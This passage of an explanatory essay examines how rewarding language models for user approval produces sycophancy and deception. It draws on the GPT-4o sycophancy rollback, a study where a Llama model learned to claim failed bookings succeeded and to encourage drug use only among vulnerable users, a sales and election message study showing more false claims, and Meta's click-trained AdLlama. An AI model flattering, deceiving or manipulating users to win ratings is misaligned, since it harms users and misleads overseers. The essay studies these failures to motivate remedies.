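The user trial was a poor way to catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on both.

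OpenAI doesn't blame the ratings alone. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A weighted sum of rewards can tip over in this way. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 0.6 points on user ratings. If the main signal has weight *w* and the ratings have weight 1 − *w*, flattery changes the total reward by

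$$0.6\,(1-w) - w$$

which is positive only when *w* is below 37.5%. A developer could cut the main signal's weight from 80% to 60% and flattery would still lose. A further cut to 35% would make flattery pay.

The episode poses a difficulty for Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which users' satisfaction adjusts the reward, because trial users' satisfaction counted in favour of this update. But it supports their claim that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. OpenAI saw the problem within days, changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

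That reassurance is weaker when the fault is harder to see. Gushing praise is easy to spot, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users would complain far less about a pleasing falsehood they already believed.

### Learning to deceive the person giving the rating

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had found much worse behaviour in a study with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

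In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

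Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic, so that most of them rated harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background, gave the harmful encouragement to them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. RL can produce this split because a policy assigns separate probabilities to its answers in each situation. The damage is also easy to miss, because someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

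Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the manipulation, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and wrote signs of vulnerability into those users' profiles. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from ratings than of how often models learn it from real users. The model is also small and old by current standards, although a more capable one might be better at finding the same strategies.

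### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for reactions that Silver and Sutton would count as grounded, such as sales and likes. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The training worked as follows:

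1. The model reads a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and writes two messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read both messages, comment on them and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the message that most people chose. In one version, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

This is imitation of the winning messages rather than full RL, but it also makes successful answers more likely. El and Zou then ran contests between each trained model and its original version, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the version that learned from comments. (Some of the paired figures in the paper's abstract come from different training runs.)

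| Task and model | Share of contests won, above 50% | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

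Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the news report to 80.

Most messages still contained no falsehood that the check could detect. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and hardly sold any better. Competition for approval therefore doesn't always favour lies, but the reward did nothing to discourage them, because the audience saw only the two messages and had no way to recognise an invented detail. The audience's comments couldn't fix this, since they explained only what people liked.

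El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches from the original and trained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The gain in persuasiveness thus extended from simulated shoppers to real people, although the test didn't measure whether false claims caused it.

### Facebook adverts and real clicks

Meta has trained a model on real people's reactions, and it did what its developers intended. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new wording for adverts. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers used the results to train a reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks per view. They then used RL to train AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scores highly.

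For ten weeks in early 2024, about 35,000 American advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model that had learned only to imitate good adverts. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a plausible range for this increase from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, which suggests they liked its proposals.

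This result is good evidence for part of Silver and Sutton's case. AdLlama started from the imitating model and improved on it through feedback from what people did. In effect, it learned more accurately which words attract clicks.

Those are beliefs about readers, not about the products in the adverts. A click records a reader's interest before they have bought or used anything, and Jiang and colleagues report no effect on truthfulness among their main results. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, which may have stopped some false claims. But advertisers can profit from exaggeration. If readers respond to adverts that play on a stereotype, the same training would teach a model to use the stereotype, much as a system rewarded for sales learns to copy its customers' discrimination.

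### Asking people later

If people react before they know enough, developers could ask for their feedback later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It gave no results to show whether this would work.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that it could. If only 5% of users notice a pleasing falsehood at once, it gets about 86% approval, compared with 60% for the truth. If half of them have noticed a month later, its approval drops to 45%, below that of the truth. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport, and someone who buys a watch case described as silicone will find out that it isn't when they open the parcel. A reward that counts refunds and complaints against a sales assistant would therefore be better than one based on sales alone.

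The drawback of waiting for later outcomes is that they are usually rarer and noisier. Jiang and colleagues explain that advertisers really want purchases, but clicks stand in for them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If an event follows a proportion *p* of views, the number of views needed to detect a given percentage improvement is roughly proportional to (1 − *p*)/*p*. Suppose 3.1% of views lead to a click and one click in 50 leads to a purchase. Detecting the same percentage improvement in purchases as in clicks would then take about 50 times as many views.

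It also becomes harder to tell which answers affected a user's satisfaction. A user who is unhappy with an assistant after six months may have received thousands of answers from it. Even long-term satisfaction can mislead, since people may remain happy with an assistant that always takes their side in family arguments.

### Checking the facts as well

Another remedy is to combine approval with a signal that doesn't depend on it. OpenAI already used several reward signals in 2025, including whether an answer was correct and whether it was safe. Its experience shows that how the signals are combined matters, because when developers add them together, a high enough score for approval can outweigh a low score for correctness.

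Developers could instead give no reward to an answer that fails a factual check, however much people like it. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for releases, promising to block a launch over problems such as deception even if the trial with users went well.

A condition like this is easy to apply when there is a record to check against. Software can compare a claim about a booking with the airline's system, or a sales pitch with the product description. Without such a record, developers may have to use another model to check the claim, and that model may have learned the same falsehood or tend to agree with the user. The filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment had mixed results, which is a reason for caution.

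Neither remedy would do much to correct the belief that the detox tea works if that belief were widespread. People who drink the tea may be just as satisfied a year later, because a healthy liver works equally well without it, and a checking model may have learned the same claim from the same websites. To correct the belief, developers would have to base the reward on something other than satisfaction, such as liver tests from people who drank the tea and people who didn't.
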